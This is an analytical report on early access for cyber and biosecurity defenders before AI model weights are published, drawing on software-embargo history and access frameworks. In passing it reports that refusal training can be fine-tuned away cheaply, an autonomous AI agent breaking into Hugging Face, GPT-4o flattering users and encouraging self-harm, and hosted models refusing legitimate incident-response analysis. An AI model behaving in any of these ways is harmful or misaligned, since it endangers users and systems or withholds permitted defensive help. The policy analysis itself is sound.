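# Early access for defenders before an AI model's weights are released

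## What early access before open release means

Early access for defenders is a proposal that developers give a powerful AI model to a chosen group before publishing it. The group might include software maintainers, operators of power grids and hospitals, or agencies that prepare for epidemics. Its members use the model to look for weaknesses that an attacker with the same model would find, and repair them before publication. Software companies have long handled newly found flaws similarly, telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Early access matters most when the developer intends to let anyone download the model, because the developer cannot take it back afterward.

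### Weights, hosted access and open release

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Producing the weights takes far more computing than copying them. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which is called hosted access. A model available only in this way is a closed model. A developer can also publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them, which makes it an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open weights from "open source" because many developers who publish weights hold back the training data and much of the code that outsiders would need to build the model themselves.

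Someone who downloads a model may still lack the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the open-weight model DeepSeek v3 locally takes eight specialised processors, which cost about $256,000, not including servers. Renting cloud computers lowers that barrier, and smaller models derived from DeepSeek's work run on a personal computer. The cost of hardware therefore delays some attackers, but also defenders with little money, such as small hospitals.

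A developer that hosts its model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show how publishing the weights reduces this control. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if the company stopped distributing it. Before that release, OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, said the standard for publication was high because the model "can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely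 over safety concerns*, 2025).

Safeguards also work poorly once a model's weights are published. Some, such as filters that block dangerous requests, sit outside the model, and anyone who runs the model themselves can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse, which a user can undo by fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods for making a model resist this withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in independent tests. Even overcoming resistance to thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars. Licence terms add little protection. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese researchers used them for military purposes anyway. A developer would not ordinarily learn of such use,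 because a model on a private machine does not send records to the developer.

The same loss of control is part of why open weights are useful to defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the company's response team first gave the evidence to hosted commercial models, which refused to analyse it because it contained real attack commands. The team finished the work on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. This is one incident, and nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such work. But it shows that withholding weights can also hurt defenders, and the case for a delay has to account for that harm.

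### The logic of the window

The early-access window is the period in which chosen defenders can use a model before its weights become public. Defenders are meant to use the model to find weaknesses in the systems they are responsible for, write and test repairs, and get them installed. The weights are released only after that, so an attacker who downloads them finds fewer weaknesses left to exploit. The delay achieves little if any of these steps fails, for example if a security team finds many flaws but ships no patches.

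*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between an attacker and a defender to explain why the order of access matters even if both sides end up with the same model. The attacker has to discover a flaw and build a working exploit, while the defender has to discover the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Each round represents a week, and each side attempts one step per round. A step that succeeds with probability κ in each round takes 1/κ rounds on average, and the expected time for a whole sequence is the sum of these averages.

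*The Oracle's Gambit* estimates that an attacker using Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, needs about 7 rounds to build an exploit for a single flaw, while a defender using it needs about 10 to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attack takes nearly 12 rounds and the defender ships first. Giving both sides the newer model at once makes both faster but leaves the defender behind. In the full game, holding the attacker one generation back lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. These numbers are rough because they rest on success rates that five simulated experts, all run on one language model, inferred from benchmark results. Every model in the exercise is also closed. The argument about the longer sequence of steps does not depend on the exact rates, so it is the better reason to take early access seriously.

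There is a complication. Attackers need not wait for the weights in question. They may steal them, train a model of their own, copy a hosted model's abilities by training on its answers, or use a rival's release. Commey therefore counts a window as successful only if defenders deploy their protection before the public release and also before a capable adversary obtains a substitute. Suppose defenders complete deployment at an average rate of μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the window lasts τ years. If the waiting times are independent and the rates constant, the probability of success is

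μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With μ = 0.5 (two years to deploy, on average) and λ = 4 (three months to find a substitute, on average), a one-year window succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, and even an endless window would succeed only one time in nine. The time defenders actually have before attackers can use an equivalent model from any source therefore needs a separate term, the head start, which a developer cannot announce as it can the length of a window.

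A defender-first window is not necessarily the best policy. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, a defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, lasting control in 18.3 per cent, and almost unrestricted publication in the rest. These shares are not probabilities, since they change considerably with the ranges chosen for the inputs. The comparison is useful for identifying the assumptions behind disagreements over policy. The window does well where publication would bring in many low-skilled attackers and wide access is still valuable to defenders. Immediate release does better where serious adversaries would soon have an equivalent model anyway and many independent defenders would make good use of the released one.

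### What a defender window is not

A delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights does not by itself give defenders early access. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Defenders had no priority during that time because any customer could use the model.

Safety testing before release is different from early access, although the two often happen in the same weeks. Testers are finished once they know what a model can do and whether the developer should change it or hold it back, while early access achieves its purpose only when somebody has fixed something. When OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time to review high-risk areas. The delay was not meant to give anyone time to repair software. In a July 2026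 statement on open weights, Anthropic asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but not for a period in which defenders could act on the results. The two activities can still help each other. For example, if testers find that a model is good at breaking into industrial control systems, the operators of those systems can learn what to prepare for.

Trusted access, in which a developer gives verified users abilities that it withholds from the public, can also look like a defender window to the defenders taking part. OpenAI's Daybreak programme supplies closed models to cybersecurity defenders, and The Next Web lists its conditions as identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. A defender in Daybreak may do the same work as one in a defender window. But Daybreak has no date on which OpenAI publishes the weights, so it can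 continue for as long as the company likes, and a defender who is late with a patch does not suddenly lose protection.

### Where the idea comes from

*Thoughts on open source AI*, a blog post that uses Meta's LLaMA-2 as its example of a current open model, describes an early and fairly complete version of the idea. Before the weights were published, somebody would have to establish and disclose what new harms the model makes possible, including after fine-tuning. The developer would then work with the affected parties until society could withstand everyone having the model. Unlike a researcher who reports a software flaw, the developer could not set a deadline, and if a remedy took ten years, the developer would have to withhold the weights for ten years. The post leaves open who the evaluator and the certifying body would be, and its author only about half endorsed the plan. The author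 also saw a weakness in it, since without a deadline the people who must make the repairs could "drag their feet forever". A commenter expected the plan to effectively ban open models.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave the idea its best-known name, the "adaptation buffer", in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but once a model has reached some level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A policy of keeping a dangerous ability from bad actors therefore has to cover more and more people and machines, and becomes more invasive as it becomes less effective. She proposes instead to treat the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones as a limited time in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can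 prepare for it.

Toner asks for large public efforts in that time, many of which need no AI: training for infrastructure operators, plans for recovery after a major cyberattack, screening of DNA orders, and stockpiles of protective equipment. Limited measures to slow the spread of an ability would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts of which abilities are coming. She concedes that the buffer may be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She does not say in the essay how long a buffer should be, who should receive models early, or what conditions would have to be met before weights were released.

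Toner's buffer is related to a defender window, but it exists whenever open models trail closed ones, without anyone having to grant it, whereas a window is one developer's decision about one model. According to figures that Commey reports, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed on cyber tasks like closed models four to seven months older, down from a lag of six to ten months in 2025. The blogger Scott Alexander relied on a similar lag, of about six months, when he discussed the threat of AI takeover in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He argued that if the closed systems are aligned, meaning that they act as people intend, they will have six months to warn people about dangerous open ones and work out a strategy. If defenders already have better closed models, early access to an open one adds less, perhaps mainly a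 model that they can run privately and without refusals. It would add most if an open model reached the frontier. In biology, the gap between open and closed models is already small on some measures. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge.

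The proposal for staged deployment by Casper and colleagues is closer to a release procedure. A developer would widen access gradually before full publication, watch for unexpected uses, and adjust its safeguards or its plans. Because the paper is a list of unsolved technical problems, it skips ordinary gated access and concentrates on more unusual intermediate forms. One is to split a model so that some layers run on the user's device and the rest stay on the developer's server. Attackers can reconstruct small hidden portions fairly easily, and nobody yet knows how the difficulty grows with a model's size. Another is encryption that lets a model compute on scrambled inputs, which in practice works only for models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. The developer would learn about the model from its first users, but the proposal gives those users no repairs to make, no timetable,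 and no say in when the next stage begins.

*Beyond the Binary*, a report by a Brussels think tank dated July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026, ties openness to demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open. For a model that exceeds some risk threshold but has clear scientific value, Özcan and colleagues suggest either limiting downloads to credentialed researchers, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do, or providing sandboxes where people can use the model without receiving its weights. A model that cannot be released safely in any form should stay unreleased. The report also recommends that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies set up monitoring teams and run exercises, which is much the kind of work defenders could do during an early access period. But it does not propose giving those agencies the model early or delaying release until they have finished. It leaves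 government safety institutes to set the risk thresholds.

### A record made mostly of closed models

None of these proposals could draw on a real case. The large programmes of 2026 provided cases, but they involved closed models, whose weights the companies kept. In April Anthropic limited access to Mythos to give cyber defenders more time to harden their systems, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026). *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) measures what the firms in that programme, Project Glasswing, did with the model. In August OpenAI delayed its forthcoming model Astra and offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of another model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

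Early-access programmes for closed models can show whether defenders with a strong model find and fix more flaws, but not whether the fixes hold once attackers run the same model on their own machines with the safeguards removed, because attackers don't have the weights. The developer of a closed model can also extend the early period or shut off access if defenders are not ready. An open-weight developer can delay publishing the weights but cannot withdraw them afterwards.

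The main exception so far is GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners would have access during that time. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). It is less clear whether this was a defender window. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the two weeks as a safety evaluation with vetted partners, which would make them testers at least as much as defenders. Two weeks is also short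 for repairs, given that Landolt and colleagues use 63 days in their model as the average time to fix a software flaw.

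## What software embargoes show

A software embargo is an agreed period in which only the people who must fix a flaw know about it. Software makers have decades of experience with embargoes, but none of it involves releasing an AI model, closed or open-weight, so it applies to defender windows only as far as the analogy holds. Z.ai gave its partners two weeks with GLM-5.3, which would be ordinary for some embargoes and far too short for others.

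### From private report to installed fix

The usual procedure is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor (the company or volunteer project responsible for the software) or to a coordinator who passes the report on. The vendor reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, then writes and tests a fix. They publish the fix and a description of the flaw on an agreed date, and users install the fix. Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, told the US Senate that the process ends only when updates are widely deployed (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). The argument for keeping the flaw secret until the fix is published is that announcing it earlier would help attackers more than defenders.

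Outsiders can see less of installation than of any other step. A chip maker may fix a driver months before a phone maker builds the fix into an update, a delay that Willis (2025), of Google Project Zero, calls the "upstream patch gap". Project Zero searches widely used products for unknown flaws, and its public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 flaws from 2026 as fixed by 3 November. The team knew when the fix first reached a user's device in only 11 of those cases. Installation becomes urgent once a fix is published, because attackers study patches to work out what was wrong. Google Project Zero (2019) therefore treats a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosing the flaw, even if nobody has labelled it as a security fix.

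### Time limits, and what AI changed

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install it. The policy also allows a grace period for vendors that will ship a fix within 14 days of the deadline, and cuts the limit to 7 days when attackers are already using the flaw. Before this, the team's researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 96.9 per cent of the team's reports within the deadline or the grace period. The comparison is the team's own, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons too, but the difference is large.

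CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter limit would not realistically help. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are exploiting the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

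The linux-distros mailing list has a much shorter limit. Its members are the security teams of Linux distributions, the packaged versions of the operating system that people install. The list is run by the Openwall project, whose *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days and a preference for fewer than 7. The short limit is easier to meet because Openwall encourages reporters to approach the software's own developers first. Ideally, the distributions then only have to adapt, test and package an existing fix. Three embargoes that Openwall logged in February and March 2026 lasted 11.7, 13.7 and 14.2 days, so these at least ran close to the maximum.

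AI-assisted discovery did not change these three headline limits in 2025 or 2026. Project Zero still applied its 90-day limit to flaws it reported on 30 October 2026. It made one change, in July 2025, when it began announcing within about a week of each report which vendor had received it, for which product, and when the deadline would expire. These announcements are meant to alert companies further down the supply chain, and they leave out the technical details. CERT/CC has no separate limit for flaws found with AI. The 14-day maximum on linux-distros was already in force in 2023.

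Other projects did change their rules. The Perl programming language's security group, CPANSec (2026), cut its default embargo from 28 to 14 days in April. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, moved from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, went furthest. Their *Security bugs* document tells anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, but not to publish the code that triggers it. For other bugs, the developers will delay a finished fix by up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

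The reasons differ. GNOME considered 90 days of secrecy a useless delay and thought a shorter deadline would probably work better even without the increase in AI-generated reports. CPANSec said many security specialists regard a flaw that AI can find as effectively public already. The Linux kernel developers had received the same AI-found bugs from several researchers at once, often on the same day. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) asked other open-source security teams whether embargoes were still worthwhile for flaws found with a language model. Lang (2026), of Red Hat, replied that independent groups were reporting the same issues to his company before embargoes ended. In the same discussion, kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h) said duplicates were arriving within the few days it took to merge a fix. Another maintainer, Willy Tarreau, said reports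 had increased from two or three a week two years earlier to five to ten a day by March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux ...*.

This evidence is testimony from the people who read the reports. They give no rate of duplication and do not separate flaws found with closed models from those found with open-weight ones. They also disagree about the remedy. GNOME's security team considers immediate disclosure "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers who would feel pressed to fix everything urgently.

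Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws, shows how short an embargo can now be. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately told kernel maintainers about the flaws on 29 and 30 April 2026 and sent patches to the developers' networking list. On 7 May he gave the details to linux-distros. The same day an unrelated person published an exploit for one of the flaws, and Kim, with the distributions' agreement, published everything. One of the flaws still had no kernel patch, and the major distributions had no fixes ready for their users.

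### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processors from companies including Intel, AMD and Arm. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions come next and starts them early. This leaves traces from which one program can infer another's data, such as passwords. Researchers told the affected companies in June 2017. Google's Project Zero extended its usual 90-day disclosure deadline to 216 days, the longest extension it had granted, because the fixes required simultaneous changes to processors' internal code and to operating systems.

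The companies planned to go public on 9 January 2018 but did so on 3 January, after outside experts noticed operating-system developers preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Manion dates the first public information to November, and thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold for a case this large. The patches were still unreliable after six months. Intel's update made computers unstable, some machines with AMD processors would not start, and an early Microsoft fix for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine.

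The choice of recipients caused the most argument. Intel first told a small group of customers about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo, and a Senate committee confirmed that Huawei also knew before publication, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. The US Department of Homeland Security and CERT/CC learned of the flaws when the public did. Intel said it had planned to tell the government beforehand, but the flaws were published early. In a letter to Congress quoted in Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*, it also defended telling only a small group, arguing that warning infrastructure operators would not have sped up the repairs and would have raised the risk of a leak.

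Intel's argument is sound for companies that write a fix but weak for those that only install it. A power company cannot repair a processor, but it must test a patch at length before putting it on a control system. The chairs of two congressional committees made this objection in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018). Manion judged the process reasonably successful but thought it put too much emphasis on preventing leaks. CERT/CC usually tells more people than the companies did, and he knew of only a few resulting leaks in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. Project Zero, by contrast, declines by default to share reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent criteria for who is included.

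Very late notice is a risky compromise between these positions. A Microsoft programme warns qualifying governments five days before a disclosure. News of Meltdown came out six days before the planned disclosure, so a warning on that schedule would have arrived after the news was public.

### Heartbleed

The embargo on Heartbleed, in 2014, was much shorter and still treated defenders unequally. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic, and it let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory. A Google researcher found it, and Google told the OpenSSL project on 1 April. Within days the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently. OpenSSL had planned to publish on 9 April, but brought the date forward to 7 April because a second discovery made a third more likely.

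Before the OpenSSL flaw was announced, Google had protected its own services, and the network companies Cloudflare and Akamai had repaired their systems after private warnings. Yahoo and Amazon's cloud business received no warning and had to patch after the announcement, when attackers could read about the flaw too. Nobody had published a rule for choosing whom to warn first. The embargo lasted less than a week and did not obviously leak. Its weakness was that advance notice depended on contacts with the finders or the OpenSSL team, which some of the sites with the most users lacked.

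### From a flaw to a model

A software embargo has a recognisable end because the code has an owner who knows what is wrong with it and can say when the fix is ready. A model comes with no list of the flaws it can find. Z.ai's ledger for GLM-5.3 already ran to thousands of vulnerabilities, and an attacker can use the same model on code that no defender has searched. Manion, discussing a single family of flaws, called disclosure between one researcher and one vendor largely solved, but disclosure among many vendors unsolved. A defender window involves many vendors and many families of flaws at once. It has to end on a set date or at some measurable level of preparation, because the flaws will never all be fixed.

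Each flaw that defenders find during an early-access window has its own embargo, which can outlast the window. Suppose a defender reports a flaw on the first day of a two-week window. When the weights are released, 76 days of the embargo remain under Project Zero's limit and 31 under CERT/CC's. The release gives everyone the means to find the flaw before the embargo ends. A window therefore needs either a cut-off for new searches some time before release or a way to shorten the embargoes still open.

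Project Zero's argument for strict deadlines applies only partly to model weights. The team thinks that publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm, because few flaws remain unfixed at the deadline and a typical report exposes only one of the several flaws that a working attack needs, leaving skilled people to do the rest. Neither reason holds for weights, because releasing them exposes every flaw the model can find, and the model can do much of the skilled work. Reaching the deadline is therefore a poor reason to release a model if flaws remain unfixed. A deadline is still necessary, because repairs can otherwise drag on indefinitely. Project Zero's limits on extensions are worth copying. The team gives a vendor a 14-day grace period only if the vendor commits to shipping a fix within it, and has made only 10 larger exceptions in 2,103 cases. A developer could similarly state, before early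 access begins, what would justify a delay and how long it could last.

Confidentiality rules are much less effective for early access to a model than for early notice of a software flaw. Members of the linux-distros mailing list may use what they learn only to fix their own distribution and, in rare cases, to protect its essential infrastructure. They may share it only with colleagues who need it for that work, and must report and investigate any leak. A member who breaks these rules exposes one flaw, but someone who misuses early access to a model can attack software unrelated to their job, so a developer has to control what recipients do with the model as well as what they tell others. When the Dirty Frag embargo broke, administrators at least learned from the full publication which parts of Linux to switch off until patches arrived. If someone steals a model, publishing its weights early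 would give it to more attackers without showing defenders what to repair.

The rules for choosing recipients transfer much better. Openwall admits a distribution to its list only if it has a public record, at least a year long, of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public, because users of a slower distribution would gain little from a few days' notice. The same test would keep a defender window from becoming a privilege for well-connected companies, although applied alone it would also shut out small hospitals and volunteer projects that are slow because they have no staff. Manion's order of notification is also useful. It starts with the makers of the original component, then moves to the companies that build it into products, and in rare cases to the service providers and infrastructure operators who must install the fix. Service providers and operators have more reason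 to get early access to a model than they had to get early notice of Meltdown, because they can use the model to search their own configurations and private code, which no vendor will do for them.

It is easier to give advance notice of a model than of a software flaw. Willis defends Project Zero's early notices by saying that they contain no technical detail that would help an attacker. A developer can similarly publish a model's name, its release date and the kinds of system it is good at breaking into. Operators without early access could then arrange staff and test their backups, and would avoid the surprise that Manion blamed for much wasted effort in January 2018. Thieves would also learn what to steal, though they could probably guess if the laboratory were well known.

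Manion's rule that broader cases need shorter embargoes is harder to apply to early access for a model. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely in both settings. But a few engineers at the right companies can write the fix for one flaw, while searching most of the world's software takes far more people, even with a powerful model. There are therefore reasons to include more recipients and allow more time than in an embargo, though both increase the risk of a leak. The duplicate reports of 2026 show a further limit, which no rule about recipients can remove. Where researchers using models already in circulation are finding the same flaws within days of one another, holding back a new model helps only with the flaws that the older ones miss.

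## Choosing which models and which defenders

Holding a model back delays everyone who would make good use of it, and the chosen defenders have to drop other work to find and fix weaknesses. Most open-weight releases do not justify this delay and extra work. Early access makes sense when a model would give attackers a dangerous ability they cannot get from models already available for download, and only if the defenders who receive it can use it to protect others.

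### Does the model need a window?

A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what is already possible. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds very little marginal risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, but most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such a baseline.

In Commey's model of substitutes, the answer also differs between attackers. If an attacker finds equivalent models at a rate of λ per year, the probability that they still lack one after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release therefore adds q × e^(−λt) to their expected capability at that point, where q is the model's usefulness to them. Suppose a foreign intelligence service needs three months on average to find a substitute (λ = 4). After a year, the release adds only about 2 per cent of q. For an amateur extortionist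 who is very unlikely to find a substitute, λ is close to zero and the release adds nearly all of q. A developer that considers only the most capable attacker could conclude that an early-access window is pointless, even though it would hold back many amateurs.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, passes the test. When Z.ai announced it in August 2026, attackers could already download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's own GLM-5.2, whose cyber abilities CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.3 was much better than both at exploiting flaws, but only slightly better at finding them. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, compared with 80.0 for Kimi K3 and 77.2 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored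 54.4, Kimi K3 32.2 and GLM-5.2 24.4. Two closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored above 76 on ExploitBench, but attackers could not download them.

Early recipients of GLM-5.3 could also help protect other people. Besides giving selected security partners access, Z.ai invited open-source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code, Axios reported. A maintainer's fix protects everyone who installs it. The case for an early-access window would have been much weaker if Z.ai had given the model only to firms checking their own office networks.

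GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from further training. Z.ai says the model's cyber ability grew faster than it expected. Anyone who relied on the tests of GLM-5.2 would have missed this increase. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends new tests whenever a developer materially changes its training methods or gives the model new tools.

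An early-access window would have achieved little in biology for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. The model nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model in practical biology, but other leading open-weight models of the time, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed comparably, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. On this measure, delaying the release would have withheld almost nothing from someone planning misuse, and biodefence agencies could have started preparing with the models already available. A model that adds nothing in biology can still add a great deal in hacking, so a developer has to repeat the comparison for each ability.

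Kimi K3 falls between the two. Four days before Moonshot published the weights, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model outperformed GLM-5.2 but never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result, in 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 of them on average. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. These results probably justify warning network operators, but not a long delay.

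Modest additions can still accumulate. ExploitBench scores for these open-weight models rose from 24 to 32 to 54 between June and August 2026. If every developer compares its model only with the latest open release, there could be several small increases without anyone preparing for their combined effect. A better baseline is the strongest model that defenders have already had time to prepare for.

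### The differential-access framework

In 2025, about a year before Project Glasswing, a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a framework that gives the fullest guidance on choosing recipients. According to *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), the framework introduced the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It covers only cybersecurity, and most of its controls are designed for a closed model that the developer can keep monitoring.

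The framework offers three approaches, which become more restrictive as the model becomes more dangerous. Promote Access is for models with modest capabilities. The developer publishes the model or offers it widely, and uses discounts, grants or technical help to get useful defenders to adopt it. Manage Access is for medium and higher risks, and gives different users different levels of access. A maker of operating systems might get the full model with minimal safeguards. A smaller security firm might be allowed to use the model to prove that a flaw is exploitable, but not to plan an attack campaign. Everyone else would get the ordinary restricted model. Deny by Default is for systems that could, for example, give a criminal group the abilities of a state. Only a few closely monitored defenders can use such a system, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments. Even then, the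 framework recommends that developers look for ways to help defenders, because an adversary might steal the system or build a similar one while defenders have no access.

A developer arrives at one of these approaches, and a plan for carrying it out, in six steps:

1. Rate the model's cyber skills. The scale, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs from 0 to 6, where 4 is a human expert and 6 a well-resourced state. The highest rating in any area counts, and the developer should allow for what others could add through fine-tuning or extra tools.
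2. Set a goal narrow enough to point to particular people. "Reducing security flaws in open-source software" leaves too many candidates. Reducing flaws in existing open-source code points to the researchers who examine such code on a large scale.
3. Assess possible defenders and select among them.
4. Settle on an approach, given the model's rating and the defenders available.
5. Plan the organisational side, including prices, training and who gets scarce computing capacity.
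6. Plan the technical side, including identity checks, limits on what each user can do, and monitoring.

Under the framework, a developer can widen access as defenders repair their systems and narrow it again if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Publishing the weights amounts to Promote Access for everyone, and the developer cannot reverse it. An open-weight developer that begins with Manage Access or Deny by Default therefore has to set a goal in step 2 that defenders can achieve before it releases the weights.

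For step 3, the framework rates defenders by criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much essential services or other organisations depend on them. Maturity combines the quality of their own security with their ability to adopt AI tools. Every recipient should have at least moderately good security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, a way to oversee how its staff use the model, and a record of resolving incidents.

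These ratings produce three archetypes. Keystone Defenders rate high on both, and include the makers of major operating systems, large cloud companies and government agencies such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Low-Maturity Critical Actors, such as many energy and water companies, run services that society depends on but lack the expertise to use AI for defence. Force Multipliers, such as university researchers and independent specialists who hunt for flaws in return for rewards, are less critical but capable. The framework prioritises Keystone Defenders and Low-Maturity Critical Actors. Force Multipliers come next, and would probably be the first to lose access if risks rose, because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

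Many Low-Maturity Critical Actors would fail the minimum conditions for direct access. The framework therefore proposes working through the companies that supply and protect them, which is one purpose of its four example schemes.

| Scheme | Approach | Who uses the model | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote Access | Many start-ups and established security vendors | Build defensive tools that infrastructure operators can adopt |
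| Authorisation for security researchers | Manage Access | Many vetted researchers | Use functions blocked for the public, such as writing test exploits, to secure open-source software |
| Rapid response force | Manage Access | A small group of Keystone Defenders | Find and fix flaws, ideally before the software ships |
| Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by Default | The developer or a government | Imitate a hostile state's attack on a defender's systems and report the weaknesses |

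The rapid response force and the testing service best fit a window of a few weeks. The accelerator depends on companies developing and selling new products, which takes much longer, so it would have to start with earlier models.

Project Glasswing, which uses a closed model, resembles the rapid response force. Ee and Kraprayoon note that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which the framework had suggested for such a group, became partners. The match was incomplete, because CISA did not have access to Mythos in April 2026, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool* (2026) says the agency received full access only in June.

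### Four defenders

A large cloud provider is an easy choice for the rapid response force and should get direct access. Amazon's cloud business alone has about 30 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, and it can repair much of its own system without waiting for customers to install anything. A large provider is also an attractive target for thieves, so the developer should examine its security as closely as its usefulness.

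An open-source maintainer fits the framework less well. The framework counts Linux among the Keystone Defenders, but a lone volunteer may look after a small library that thousands of products contain. Ee and Kraprayoon mention LiteLLM, a package that many AI agent frameworks rely on. Attackers slipped code into it that stole login details. Such a maintainer plays a highly critical role but would fail a corporate security review. Because the code is public, the AI developer can scan it on its own servers and send the maintainer tested patches along with the findings. The maintainer then needs no access to the model. Findings without patches would only add to the flood of reports that Linux kernel maintainers already describe.

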